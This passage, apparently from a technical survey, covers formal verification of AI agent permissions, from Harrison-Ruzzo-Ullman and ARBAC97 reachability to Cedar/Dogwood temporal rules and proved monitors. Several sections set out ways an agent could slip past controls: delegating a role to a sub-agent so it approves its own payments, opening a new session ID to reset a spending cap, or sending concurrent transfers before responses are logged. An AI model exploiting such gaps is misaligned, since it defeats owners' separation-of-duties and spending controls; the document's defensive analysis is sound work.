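The theorem still allows proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues expect verifiers to work on restricted or individual cases, and they compare the theorem with a known result about grammars. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people write grammars for programming languages and prove them unambiguous. But choosing one system and studying it closely may not be enough, because for some fixed sets of commands, no procedure can decide the question for every possible starting matrix.

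Harrison and colleagues found one class of systems that is decidable even though it allows creation. In this class, which they call unrealistic, every command performs a single operation. Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations, as does the `take_Approver` command above.

Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the original definition of safety counts a right as leaked even if a subject had it at the start, lost it and got it back. An agent that starts as Approver, drops the role and takes it again has therefore caused a leak. They argue for comparing each later matrix with the starting one instead, and show that safety is still undecidable under this definition. They also found an error in the original analysis of single-operation commands and repaired the proof.

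*SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agent interactions, makes a different undecidability claim. It argues that agents with memory and tools can carry out any computation, so predicting whether one will take a sensitive action is equivalent to predicting whether a program will ever stop. It concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. That conclusion is too strong for permissions, because reachability analysis covers every permitted sequence of role changes, and its result doesn't depend on which one the agent follows. The payment agent satisfies (B) even if its behaviour is completely unpredictable.

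### The take-grant model

Unlimited creation doesn't always make the problem undecidable. The take-grant model, also from the 1970s, represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights. It has four fixed rules:

- A subject can create a new node and give itself rights over it.
- A subject can give up its own rights.
- If X has the right `take` over Y, X can copy any right that Y has.
- If X has the right `grant` over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.

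These rules allow more than they seem to. Suppose agent X has `take` over agent Y, and X may approve payments. Rights appear to flow only from Y to X. But Y can obtain X's permission if X cooperates:

1. Y creates a helper, V, and gives itself `take` and `grant` over it.
2. X takes from Y the right `grant` over V.
3. X grants V the permission to approve payments.
4. Y takes that permission from V.

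If every node is an active subject, a right can pass along any chain of `take` and `grant` arrows, whichever way they point. If some nodes are passive files, the chain has to meet further conditions. In both cases, an algorithm only has to search the starting graph for suitable paths, so its running time is linear in the size of that graph, however many nodes the subjects might create later.

The payment agent's rules don't fit this model because none of the four rules can express the condition "take Approver only when not Preparer". Invariant (B) would therefore depend on something outside the model.

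### Which rules make role reachability hard

In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues observe that many models that make safety easy to analyse have had little influence on real systems, probably because they are too simple or too obscure. The paper instead studies ARBAC97, a widely cited scheme for administering roles.

In ARBAC97, an assignment rule specifies an administrative role, a condition on the user's current roles, and the role that the user may receive. A removal rule specifies an administrative role and a role that its members may remove from any user. Exclusion constraints list roles that no user may hold at the same time. The payment agent fits this model if we assume an administrator who grants every permitted request.

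Jha and colleagues ask whether a user can ever hold a given role. A question about a combination of roles reduces to this question. For (B), the analyst adds an artificial role, Conflict, that an administrator can assign only to an agent that holds both Preparer and Approver, and asks whether any agent can reach Conflict.

The difficulty depends on which kinds of rule the policy contains. In the table, a negative condition requires the user not to hold a given role. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but every known method of finding them takes exponential time in the worst case.

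| What the rules contain | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, with negative conditions or with both positive conditions and exclusions | PSPACE-complete | The shortest path to a role may be exponentially long |
| The same, but without removal | NP-complete | A path has at most one step per role, but there may be exponentially many paths |
| Removal and positive conditions only | Polynomial | An extra role never blocks an assignment |
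| Removal and exclusions, but no conditions | Polynomial | One can remove every removable role and then try the assignment |

Allowing roles to be removed makes paths long because a user may have to gain and lose the same roles many times. The search still needs little memory, since it only has to record the user's current roles. To prove that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Jha and colleagues simulate a Turing machine with a limited tape. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* also proves that reachability is PSPACE-complete.

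In the third row of the table, a program can assign every role whose conditions the user meets and repeat until nothing changes. It can ignore removals because losing a role never helps. Negative conditions break this method. In the payment agent's policy, taking Preparer blocks Approver, so a program that only adds roles could add Preparer and stop before reaching Approver. Exclusion constraints have much the same effect, because a rule that excludes a pair of roles can be rewritten as a negative condition on assigning each of them.

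The payment agent's policy has both role removal and negative conditions, which puts it in the hardest class, but with only three roles this doesn't matter. A larger policy could be simplified using the table, for example by dropping negative conditions. That may be impossible if the owner wants roles to exclude each other, but the owner could still remove conditions that don't help enforce the exclusions. Jha and colleagues note that the role scheme in Oracle's database has no conditions on assignment, so it is among the easy cases.

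### Whom the answer depends on

A reachability result also depends on whose actions the analyst includes. If the analysis includes a system administrator who can assign any role, every combination is reachable and the result is useless. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted subjects before the analysis. Jha and colleagues specify the trusted principals as part of the question and ask whether the others can reach a forbidden state without their help.

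They illustrate this with a bank where nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier. Adam administers the loan officer role and Andy the cashier role. Bob, a loan officer, can't become a cashier if Adam is trusted not to take part, because only Adam can remove Bob's present role, and the exclusion constraint prevents Andy from adding the new one first. The analysis confirms that any such move requires at least two administrators to cooperate, as the bank wants.

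The cautious choice is to treat an AI agent as untrusted, since nobody can guarantee which permitted actions it will choose. The owner might trust the person who approves exceptional role changes, but the proof then depends on that person's care. Someone who clicks "allow" without reading should not be on the trusted list.

The same methods can check that an agent doesn't lose a role it needs. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* calls this availability, meaning that a group of administrators can't remove a user from a role. The owner of an agent may also want the opposite guarantee, that somebody can always remove the agent from the Approver role.

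### Attributes and groups

Reachability is as hard to decide for other user attributes as it is for roles. GURA is a scheme for administering user attributes that extends the ideas of ARBAC97. Gupta and Sandhu (2021), in *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy*, report an earlier proof that reachability in GURA is PSPACE-complete. They then add groups, so that users inherit attributes from their groups, and show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete. Under further restrictions, they give polynomial-time algorithms that also return a plan, a sequence of administrative steps that produces the requested attributes.

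Groups create errors that are easy to overlook. In one of their examples, an administrator may give a user access to room 1.02 only if she is a graduate student and has no access to room 2.01. Users become graduate students by joining a group, and another rule can give that group access to 2.01 through a junior group. A user can get access to both rooms if she joins the group and receives access to 1.02 before the junior group receives access to 2.01. She then inherits access to 2.01, and no rule checks the combination.

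The payment agent would have the same weakness if it could inherit roles from a group. It could take Preparer while the group had no roles, and an administrator could then give Approver to the whole group. The condition "does not hold Preparer" applies when an agent asks for Approver, not when its group changes. To preserve (B), the rule for changing a group would have to check every member's roles.

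The attributes in this analysis take values from finite lists. Gupta and Sandhu cite another result showing that reachability becomes undecidable when roles have parameters with infinitely many possible values. An example might be the role "Approver of payment n", where n can be any number. Policies that create a separate role for each payment may therefore be much harder to analyse than policies with a fixed list of roles.

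### Removing irrelevant rules

Worst-case results don't determine how long a typical policy takes. Jha and colleagues tested two existing tools on role policies. NuSMV is a model checker, which explores a system's states to test whether a property always holds, and XSB is a logic programming system. Before running either tool, the researchers removed rules that could not affect the answer.

Their first method starts from the user's initial roles and discards assignment rules whose conditions nobody could ever meet. The second starts from the role in question and keeps only the roles it depends on, directly or through other rules. If the payment agent's policy had 27 more roles that no rule for Preparer or Approver mentioned, the second method would discard them all. It would also discard Reader, leaving four combinations of roles to examine instead of 2^30.

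The reduction left only 20 rules in one randomly generated policy with 100 roles and 250 rules. The model still had about 10^49 possible states, but only 75,264 were reachable, and NuSMV finished in 0.94 seconds. Without the reduction, NuSMV did not finish within 30 minutes. A smaller policy, with 25 roles and 79 rules, took NuSMV 73 seconds because 57 rules remained, and XSB ran out of memory on it after 17 minutes. The number of relevant rules was therefore a better guide to running time than the number of roles.

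Jha and colleagues expect that most questions about a large organisation will involve only a small part of its policy. This is plausible where departments have separate roles, but it may be less true of a general-purpose agent whose work connects many departments.

### Searching backwards from a violation

An SMT solver can reason about a whole set of states as one formula instead of listing them. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* (Armando and Ranise, 2010) uses this to search backwards from the forbidden states. Each round adds the states that could lead, in one permitted step, to a state already found. If the starting state appears, a forbidden state is reachable. If a round adds nothing new and the starting state has not appeared, no forbidden state is reachable.

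For (B), the forbidden states are those with `preparer and approver`. The search considers each kind of role change that could have come last:

```
last step         what must be true before it
take Approver     preparer  and  not preparer     impossible
take Preparer     approver  and  not approver     impossible
drop Preparer     (preparer is false afterwards)  impossible
drop Approver     (approver is false afterwards)  impossible
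```

In the first line, the agent must already hold Preparer, because taking Approver doesn't change that role. But the rule for taking Approver requires that the agent not hold Preparer, so this line adds no states. Reading, drafting and approving payments don't change roles, so they add no states either, and the search ends after one round. The agent starts with only Reader, which is not a forbidden state, so (B) holds.

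Now suppose an administrator adds a role for emergencies, OnCall. Any agent may take OnCall at any time, and an agent that holds it may take Approver without meeting the usual condition. The search now continues, as follows if one leaves out the branches that don't matter:

```
round 0:   preparer and approver
round 1:   preparer and on_call      next step: take Approver
round 2:   preparer                  next step: take OnCall
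round 3:   not approver              next step: take Preparer
```

The starting state satisfies `not approver`, so the violation is reachable. Reading the steps from the bottom up gives the counterexample, in which the agent takes Preparer, then OnCall, then Approver. A reviewer who looked only at the new rules might find them sensible for emergencies and miss how they combine with Preparer.

Armando and Ranise also describe a check that needs less computation, which is whether an invariant is inductive. An inductive invariant is true at the start, and every permitted step from a state that satisfies it leads to another such state. Checking this takes two solver queries and no repeated search. (B) passes, for the reasons given in the first table, but a true invariant can fail. Suppose an agent could take a role called Auditor only while holding both Preparer and Approver. Under the original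 rules, it would be true that nobody ever holds Auditor, but the second query would return an agent with both roles that takes Auditor. The analyst would have to add (B) to the invariant to exclude that impossible state. The backward search finds that the state is impossible in its second round, without this addition.

### Any number of agents

A proof of (B) by backward search also covers any number of payment agents, because Armando and Ranise's formulas refer to "some user" without fixing how many there are. An analysis that lists states applies only to a fixed number of users, such as 1,000, and the analyst has to repeat it when the number changes. Armando and Ranise also prove that the backward search always ends.

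This is compatible with the undecidability result because the rules here are weaker. In the Turing machine proof, each subject owns the next, and these links order the subjects like cells on a tape. Role membership is a fact about a single agent, so rules that test only a fixed list of roles cannot put agents in order.

The framework restricts negative conditions when senior roles include the powers of junior ones. A rule can require that nobody has assigned a role to the user directly, but it generally can't require that the user also lacks every senior role that includes it. The payment agent's roles have no such hierarchy, so the restriction doesn't affect it. If the list of roles is known and finite, an analyst can also rewrite the rules to eliminate the hierarchy.

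The method's formulas quickly became too large for the solvers, so Armando and Ranise added ways to simplify them. They compared their prototype, ASSA, with an existing tool on randomly generated policies. In the most informative group of tests, the target was a combination of one to four roles, with 32 problems for each size. Both tools solved every problem within the 1,800-second limit. ASSA was slower for one or two target roles, about equal for three and faster for four. This is encouraging for larger combinations, but the policies were synthetic, and because they used fixed numbers of users and roles, the tests did not measure the method's main advantage.

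### Mohawk and VAC

Another way to reduce the work is to analyse a simplified policy first. *MOHAWK* (Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool that starts with a policy containing only the role in question and the administrative roles. If a model checker finds no violation, Mohawk adds the roles mentioned in the rules for the role in question, then, if needed, the roles mentioned in their rules, and so on.

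In their example, Alice is an administrator and Bob belongs to Accounting and Audit. The question is whether Bob can join the budget committee. Members of Finance can join it, and a faulty rule admits to Finance anyone who is in both Accounting and Audit. Mohawk proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the committee and the administrator's role, and finds no path.
2. It adds Finance, and still finds no path because Bob is not a member.
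3. It adds Accounting and Audit, and finds that Alice can assign Bob to Finance and then to the committee.

Mohawk never has to add the two roles for technical staff. Every simplified policy permits only steps that the real one also permits, so any violation Mohawk finds is also possible under the real policy. If it finds none, the real policy may still allow a violation unless Mohawk has added all the relevant roles. The method therefore saves the most time on policies that contain errors.

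The example contains a second error. Jayaraman and colleagues say that Bob can't join the committee under the intended rule, which requires a user to be in Accounting and not in Audit. However, their policy also lets Alice remove Bob from Audit. She can then assign him to Finance and the committee, so correcting the rule only makes the path one step longer. A condition such as "not in Audit" restricts only the roles someone holds at that moment, and a removal rule can make it true. Running the tool again after the correction would reveal the longer path.

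Mohawk can also limit how many steps the model checker must search. Jayaraman and colleagues prove that if a violation exists in a policy with n roles, some path reaches it within 2^(n-1) + 1 steps. For the seven roles in their example the limit is 65, although no path needs more than four steps. With 30 roles, the limit exceeds 536 million. Mohawk lowers it by examining how the rules restrict particular roles. If the model checker searches up to a valid limit without finding a violation, none exists.

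VAC, another tool for role policies, is better suited to proving that a policy is correct. It translates the policy into a program and uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analysis tracks ranges of possible values instead of exact ones, so this simplified version of the policy covers at least everything the real policy can do. If the simplified version has no violation, neither does the real policy. A violation in the simplified version may be a false alarm, which the analyst has to check by other means. Because VAC can quickly confirm that a policy has no errors, it complements Mohawk, which quickly confirms errors that exist.

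### Agents that create other agents

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have applied ARBAC97 reachability or the take-grant model to AI agents. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) includes Harrison and colleagues' result in its history of the field, but researchers have mostly tried to restrict delegation rather than calculate what access it could eventually give an agent.

The usual restriction is that permissions may only shrink as they pass down a delegation chain. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a trusted adapter converts the user's authorization into an initial grant that limits the purpose, the operations and the depth of delegation. A sub-agent's grant can tighten any of its parent's limits but never loosen them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also recommends passing on only the permissions a subtask requires. It proposes "meta-permissions" that control which permissions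 an agent may grant to others, much as ARBAC97's assignment rules do for administrators.

This restriction answers one reachability question by design. If no agent can grant more than it has, no descendant can exceed the initial grant, however many agents there are. But it doesn't settle questions about combinations. Suppose the payment agent can pass a role it holds to a sub-agent:

```
step                               agent 7      sub-agent 7b
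1  agent 7 takes Approver          Approver     -
2  agent 7 starts 7b with it       Approver     Approver
3  agent 7 drops Approver          -            Approver
4  agent 7 takes Preparer          Preparer     Approver
```

Neither agent ever holds both roles, so (B) is true of each. The delegation also followed the rules, because agent 7 held Approver when it passed the role on. Yet agent 7 can now draft payments and ask its own sub-agent to approve them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure where an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches another agent to act for it. To detect the four-step version, the owner has to check whether an agent and its descendants can ever hold both roles between them.

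The answer depends on how revocation works. The Coalition for Secure AI's advice on withdrawn delegations would suggest that when an agent drops a role, every agent that received the role from it loses it too. Under that rule, step 3 takes Approver away from 7b and the sequence fails. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a less strict system, VERA, which keeps access to a shared agent valid while at least one independent chain of authorization remains. Under a similar rule for roles, 7b could keep Approver if another agent had also delegated it to 7b.

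A cap on the total number of agents limits how many role combinations are possible. With ten agents and three roles, for example, there are at most 2^30, and a model checker may need to examine far fewer. *Overlaying Governance* includes depth-limited delegation, but a depth limit alone does not cap the number of agents, because one agent could still start any number of children.

Existing tools would still need some adaptation. ARBAC97 and Mohawk keep administrative roles separate from ordinary ones, so the rules under analysis never change who can grant roles. That separation doesn't hold when agents pass on roles they receive. Jha and colleagues show that role reachability remains in PSPACE without it, but the search has to track every agent's roles at once. If a runtime lets agents start others but allows only a separate service to grant roles, the analyst can again track one agent at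 a time for invariants like (B).

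## What happens to verification when rules refer to the agent's past actions?

Recording the drafter on each payment was enough for invariant (C). A limit such as "at most $5,000 in transfers every five minutes" is harder because it depends on several earlier actions. A rule needs a temporal condition to enforce it.

In August 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an open-source policy language that adds temporal conditions to Cedar. AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, supports it. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, so a monitor can enforce a rule that uses them, but those tools can't analyse it in advance.

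### Invariant (C) as a temporal rule

Dogwood keeps Cedar's permit and forbid rules and its default denial, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause, which searches a log of earlier tool calls. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AgentCore logs a request event for each authorized call, a response event when the tool finishes successfully, and an error event when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. Every event includes the caller's identity and the call's inputs, but only response events include the outputs.

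With shortened action names, a rule for invariant (C) could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"draft"::response{
        eventResource:    resource,
        eventPrincipal:   principal,
        output.paymentId: context.input.paymentId
    }
};
```

The condition is true if, in the last 24 hours, the same principal successfully drafted the payment it is now trying to approve. In AgentCore, `resource` is the gateway that handles the calls, so the rule has to identify the payment by comparing the payment number the drafting tool returned with the one in the approval request.

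Cedar can't search a log. Dogwood therefore translates each temporal condition into a field of the request's context, and an interpreter fills in that field from the log before Cedar decides. Suppose the field for this rule is called `drafted_before`. When agent 7 asks to approve payment 1042, which it drafted an hour ago, the decision takes three steps:

1. The interpreter searches the log and finds agent 7's draft of payment 1042.
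2. It sets `context.drafted_before` to true.
3. Cedar evaluates the rule `forbid approve when context.drafted_before` and denies the request.

If a colleague had drafted the payment, the field would be false and the approval would go through.

Matching on the response event creates a small risk. AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes, and AWS advises waiting for that record before making a call that depends on it. If a permit rule requires the earlier action, an agent that doesn't wait is refused. But this forbid rule won't block an approval that arrives before the log contains the draft. The rule also misses the draft if the tool creates the payment and then returns an error, because an error event has no outputs. Both problems disappear if the caller chooses the payment number, since the rule can then match the request event.

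### Metric first-order temporal logic

Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that the logic has variables for things such as agents and payments. "Temporal" means that it can refer to other moments, and "metric" means that it can put time limits on them. The rule above enforces this formula:

```
at every moment, for every agent a and payment p:
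    if approve(a, p)  then not  formerly[24h] draft(a, p)
```

A log is a finite sequence of events with their times. Two operators cover most rules about the past, where A and B stand for any conditions and w for a length of time:

```
formerly[w] B    B was true at some event at most w ago
A since[w] B     B was true at some event at most w ago,
                 and A has been true at every event after it
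```

The `since` operator suits permissions that a later event can cancel. In one of AWS's examples, a transfer requires an approval within the last hour and no completed transfer since that approval. This rule is meant to limit each approval to one transfer. Other operators count events or add up the values of a field across events.

Counting events is of limited use for separation of duties. AWS warns that `count` measures how many events match, not how many different callers made them, so a rule that requires two approvals would accept both from the same agent. InfoQ lists an operator for counting distinct values in the open-source language, but AWS's documentation for AgentCore mentions only counts and sums.

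### Three transfers and a $5,000 cap

The choice between requests and responses has larger consequences when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ retells an example from AWS's announcement. A rule caps transfers at $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has settled. The outcome depends on which events the rule adds up:

| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
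|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

If the rule totals responses, the total stays at zero because no transfer has finished when the monitor decides, so all $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word makes the rule total requests instead, which includes the transfers still under way and the current one.

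A running total that an application keeps for Cedar has the same weakness. Adding up requests fixes this if the gateway records each request before deciding the next one.

A total computed from responses can be too low even if the transfers run one after another, because the current transfer has no response yet. When the third transfer arrives, the total is $4,000, so the rule has to add the current amount itself to keep that transfer from exceeding the cap. A total computed from requests is more cautious, because it still includes transfers that the monitor allows but the bank then rejects.

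Some rules can't simply check for requests instead of responses. AWS's example is a cool-down that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If the rule checked for a transfer request, each new transfer would match its own request, and the rule would block every transfer. AWS's rule therefore checks for a response, as does its rule for single-use approvals. By the reasoning in the table, both rules have a gap. Two transfers that arrive together could both go through on one approval, because neither has completed. Models in Santos-Grueiro's experiments did send pairs of writes like this. For the cool-down, the owner could close the gap by counting requests and forbidding a transfer when the count exceeds one.

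### Why checking a log is easier than analysing a rule

To check a log, a monitor only has to consider events that have already happened. MonPoly, a tool for monitoring this logic, can do so while a system runs or afterwards from stored logs, as described by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*. For invariant (C), a monitor could keep a table of recent drafts:

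```
agent       payment     drafted at
agent-7     1042        09:14
agent-9     1043        09:20
```

The monitor adds a row to a table after each draft and deletes rows more than 24 hours old. When an approval arrives, it looks for a row with the same agent and payment. For a `since` condition, it also deletes rows when a cancelling event occurs. A busy agent makes the table longer and the check slower, but the check always ends.

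The monitor's tables have to be finite. "Agent 7 has not drafted payment p" is true of infinitely many payment numbers, so the monitor can't list them all. It can check this condition only alongside another that limits p to finitely many values, such as "agent 7 is asking to approve payment p".

Monitoring algorithms for the full range of operators are complicated, and a mistake in one could let a violation go undetected. VeriMon, a monitor for the same logic as MonPoly, uses an algorithm that its developers proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. When they compared its output with that of two unverified monitors, they found discrepancies. With such a proof, users no longer have to trust the monitor's evaluation of formulas, but they still have to trust the log. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers say that anyone who runs the language needs trusted timestamps, authenticated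 events and durable storage.

Analysis before deployment is harder because it must determine whether any possible log obeys the rules but breaks an invariant. Logs can have any length and mention any number of payments. For the full logic, no procedure can always decide whether some log satisfies a formula. One reason is that the logic contains ordinary first-order logic. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide, for every first-order formula, whether some finite set of data tables makes it true.

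This result has the same limits as the one about access matrices. It applies to the logic as a whole, but Dogwood uses only a subset. AgentCore also limits each policy to three temporal operators. Many individual rules are probably easy to analyse, and a suitable subset might be decidable.

InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because temporal rules lose Cedar's analysis. That seems sensible, since teams that need only plain Cedar rules keep their proofs. Teams with temporal rules can use a log-only mode, which records what a rule would have decided without blocking anything. This test is useful but covers only the sequences of actions that occur.

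### Treating history as an unknown

The translation into a context field may make it possible to recover part of the analysis. The method below is an inference from how the translation works, and AWS's documentation does not describe it.

After translation, a temporal policy is a Cedar policy with one extra field for each temporal condition. A solver can treat each of these fields as an unknown, like the amount or the roles. `drafted_before` is either true or false for any real log, and the solver checks both cases, so the analysis is still sound. If the solver finds no violation, none is possible under the rules, whatever the agent did earlier.

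A violation of (C) would be an allowed approval with `drafted_before = true`. The proof works like the proof of (A), but it does not show that `drafted_before` has the correct value, which depends on the interpreter and the log.

The analysis is no longer complete, however, because the solver can choose values that no log could produce. Suppose the policy contains two forbid rules, one for drafts within the last hour and one for drafts within the last 24 hours. An administrator deletes the one-hour rule because it is redundant. When the solver compares the two versions, it reports that the new one is more permissive and gives this example:

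```
drafted_1h = true,   drafted_24h = false
```

This counterexample is spurious because a draft from the last hour is also a draft from the last 24 hours. The analyst can exclude it by adding the assumption `if drafted_1h then drafted_24h`. The solver then finds the two versions equivalent.

Running totals need similar assumptions. Suppose the owner wants to prove that the $5,000 cap also blocks any single transfer above $5,000. The solver might return a counterexample with an amount of 6,000 and a total of 0, which is impossible because the total includes the current request. Adding `total >= amount` completes the proof, but this assumption is false if earlier amounts can be negative. AWS's sample transfer tool defines the amount as an integer with no stated minimum. If the tool accepted a transfer of −$5,000, the cap would allow a later one of $10,000. Somebody has to justify each assumption,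 because one that removes a false alarm can also hide a real violation.

This method also cannot prove the cap itself, because it examines one decision at a time. A proof about a series of transfers needs a model of the log. For a five-minute cap, the proof is short enough to do by hand. When the monitor allowed the last transfer in any five-minute period, the total for the preceding five minutes, including that transfer, was at most $5,000. That total included every transfer in the period, so they add up to at most $5,000. This assumes that no amount is negative, that the log is complete, and that all the transfers belong to one session.

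### When the history starts again

The assumption about sessions is the easiest to break. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session and that the caller supplies the session ID with every request. Under a temporal policy, AgentCore rejects a request without an ID, but a new ID starts an empty history. A caller with a $5,000 transfer limit could therefore transfer that amount in one session, open another and transfer $5,000 more. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller.

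How serious this is for an agent depends on who sets the ID. If the operator's program sets it and the language model controls only the arguments of its tool calls, the model can't reset its history. But an agent that can write and run programs might be able to send its own requests to the gateway with a new ID. The operator should therefore assign IDs in a component the agent can't reach.

The temporal version of (C) has the same weakness. If agent 7 drafts a payment in one session and approves it in another, the second session's log contains no draft, so the forbid rule doesn't match. The owner could instead permit approval only when the log contains a draft by a different principal. The policy would then refuse approvals when the log is empty, but it would also refuse legitimate approvals whenever the drafter and the approver work in separate sessions.

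A role change might also clear the history if it changes the agent's identity. AWS's documentation says that the session determines the history, but HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a republished AWS post, says that the principal and session ID together identify it. If the second description is right, an agent that became a different principal when it took the Approver role would start with an empty history.

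Updating a temporal policy can let an agent exceed both the old and new limits. When an administrator adds or updates such a policy, AgentCore ends the active sessions, and an agent must open a new one to continue. AWS does this because the recorded history no longer matches the rules. Suppose an agent has just transferred $4,000 when the administrator lowers the cap from $5,000 to $3,000. In its new session, the agent can transfer another $3,000, for a total of $7,000 within five minutes.

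AgentCore also limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, and each condition can cover only the previous 24 hours. That is long enough for a daily cap on approvals but too short for a rule covering an annual audit. Even within a single session, the payment agent could draft a payment on Monday and approve it on Wednesday, because the draft would fall outside the 24-hour window.

For (C), the `drafted_by` attribute from the earlier repair is therefore the better choice because it stays with the payment when sessions end or policies change. Temporal conditions are more useful for limits and the order of steps within one task, provided every relevant call passes through the gateway. AWS notes that temporal sessions don't extend across its accounts or regions. Any other infrastructure a request passes through must forward a token that AgentCore uses to connect the agent's actions.

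### Later releases

AWS first released Dogwood's interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production. The AWS Open Source Blog has since announced the Dogwood Local Engine, described as "temporal governance for agent actions", and Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood. NVIDIA is working towards the same combination of history-based rules and formal proof in OpenShell, and Raman lists both a prover and temporal policies among its coming features.

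InfoQ reports that Dogwood's roadmap includes rules about what must eventually happen. Such a rule might require somebody to eventually approve or cancel every draft. A monitor that can only block calls can't enforce this, because blocking one call doesn't cause another to happen.

AWS Greenlight may restore some of the missing analysis. AWS announced the service on 1 December 2026 and offers it as a preview (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). A language model drafts policies from material such as company procedures and logs of tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find rules that conflict and paths to resources the agent should not reach (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). It deploys the approved policies to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box.

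Frank Dickson, an industry analyst, says that rules in Greenlight can depend on earlier events in a task and that Greenlight's solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools (quoted in CBINEWS, *AWS推出Greenlight*, 2026). If he is right, AWS now analyses at least some temporal rules before enforcing them, which Cedar's tools could not do in August.

Dickson also points out several limits. Some of Greenlight's checks end without a conclusion. The analysis assumes that tools report their results correctly, so a proof would not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The permissions check covers only the runtime and gateway that the owner specifies, but an agent may have access to another gateway. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems, so Greenlight may not yet detect that agent 7 can draft a payment and have its own sub-agent approve it.

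## Can a monitor that remembers past actions itself be proved correct?

An analysis that treats the agent's history as an unknown leaves out the program that records that history. In 2026, several research groups included that program in their proofs. A proof about a monitor can show that it always makes the decision its rules require. A more ambitious proof shows that, under a particular set of rules, an invariant stays true through every possible sequence of calls.

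Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, prove that a monitor's decisions match its rules for every log of calls. The monitor, LeanGuard, is a Lean program whose rules can refer to earlier calls through operators such as "once" and "since". The proof checks the program against a separate definition of each rule's meaning, written as a statement about the log. LeanGuard allows a call only if a permit rule matches, every requirement holds, no forbid rule matches and no relevant rule causes an error. Cedar, by contrast, skips a forbid rule that causes an error. LeanGuard also logs each call before the tool runs, so its rules can cover calls still under way.

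A monitor can be proved correct and still enforce an unhelpful policy. On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the rules in that test didn't allow them to write anything.

### Permissions that an agent can use up

Some permissions are good for a limited number of uses, such as one approval or five messages. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such permissions and a core, written in Lean, that checks every call. A policy contains two ordered lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the limits set by the application. Each permission has a quota of one use unless the policy's author sets another number. For each call, the core goes down each list and deducts one use from the first matching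 permission that has any left. If either list has no such permission, the core refuses the call.

The core deducts the use before the tool runs and never restores it, so a payment that times out still counts. This is the cautious choice because the money may already have left the account.

Quotas make it risky to edit a policy. Suppose a task may delete object B once and object A once, and the permission for B comes first. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either object:

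```
permissions, in order      delete A, then B       delete A, then A
B once;       A once       both allowed           second refused
A or B once;  A once       second refused         both allowed
```

Under the new list, deleting A uses up the first permission, because that permission now matches. Only the second is left, and it covers A but not B, so the agent can delete A again. Widening one permission has blocked a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one.

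Comparing single requests would miss the problem. At the start of a task, the new list allows every request that the old one allows, so the edit looks like a simple extension. A test that deletes B and then A would also miss the problem, because it would succeed under both lists.

No rule for choosing which permission to use up can avoid this in every case. Suppose one permission covers A or B, the other covers A or C, and the agent first deletes A. Using up the first permission prevents the agent from deleting B later, and using up the second prevents it from deleting C. The monitor must choose between them before the agent makes its next request. Shivakumar and colleagues take this argument from earlier work by Barth and Mitchell on licences for digital media. They keep the simple rule of using up the first matching permission, so the order of the list determines which one is used.

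### Proving that a revision keeps every workflow

To prove that an edit preserves all workflows, Shivakumar and colleagues look for a simulation, which is a relation between the counters of the old and new lists as both process the same calls. The relation must hold at the start. Whenever it holds and the old list allows a call, the new list must allow that call too, and the relation must still hold afterwards. By induction, the new list then allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, whatever its length.

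For a higher quota, the relation is that each permission has at least as many uses left in the new list as in the old. Suppose the old list charges its third permission for a call. The new list charges the third or an earlier one:

- If it charges the third, both lists lose one use there, and the relation still holds.
- If it charges the first, the old list must have had no uses left there, or it would have charged the first as well. The new list had at least one use and now has zero or more, so it still has no fewer than the old list.

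No simulation exists for the widened deletion permission. After the agent deletes A, the old list still allows it to delete B, but the new list does not.

Adding a permission at the end of a list always preserves workflows. So does swapping two neighbouring permissions if no call could match both. For other edits, a Python program proposes a table of old and new counter values. Lean then checks that the table is a simulation, so a bad proposal can fail the check but can't lead to a false certificate.

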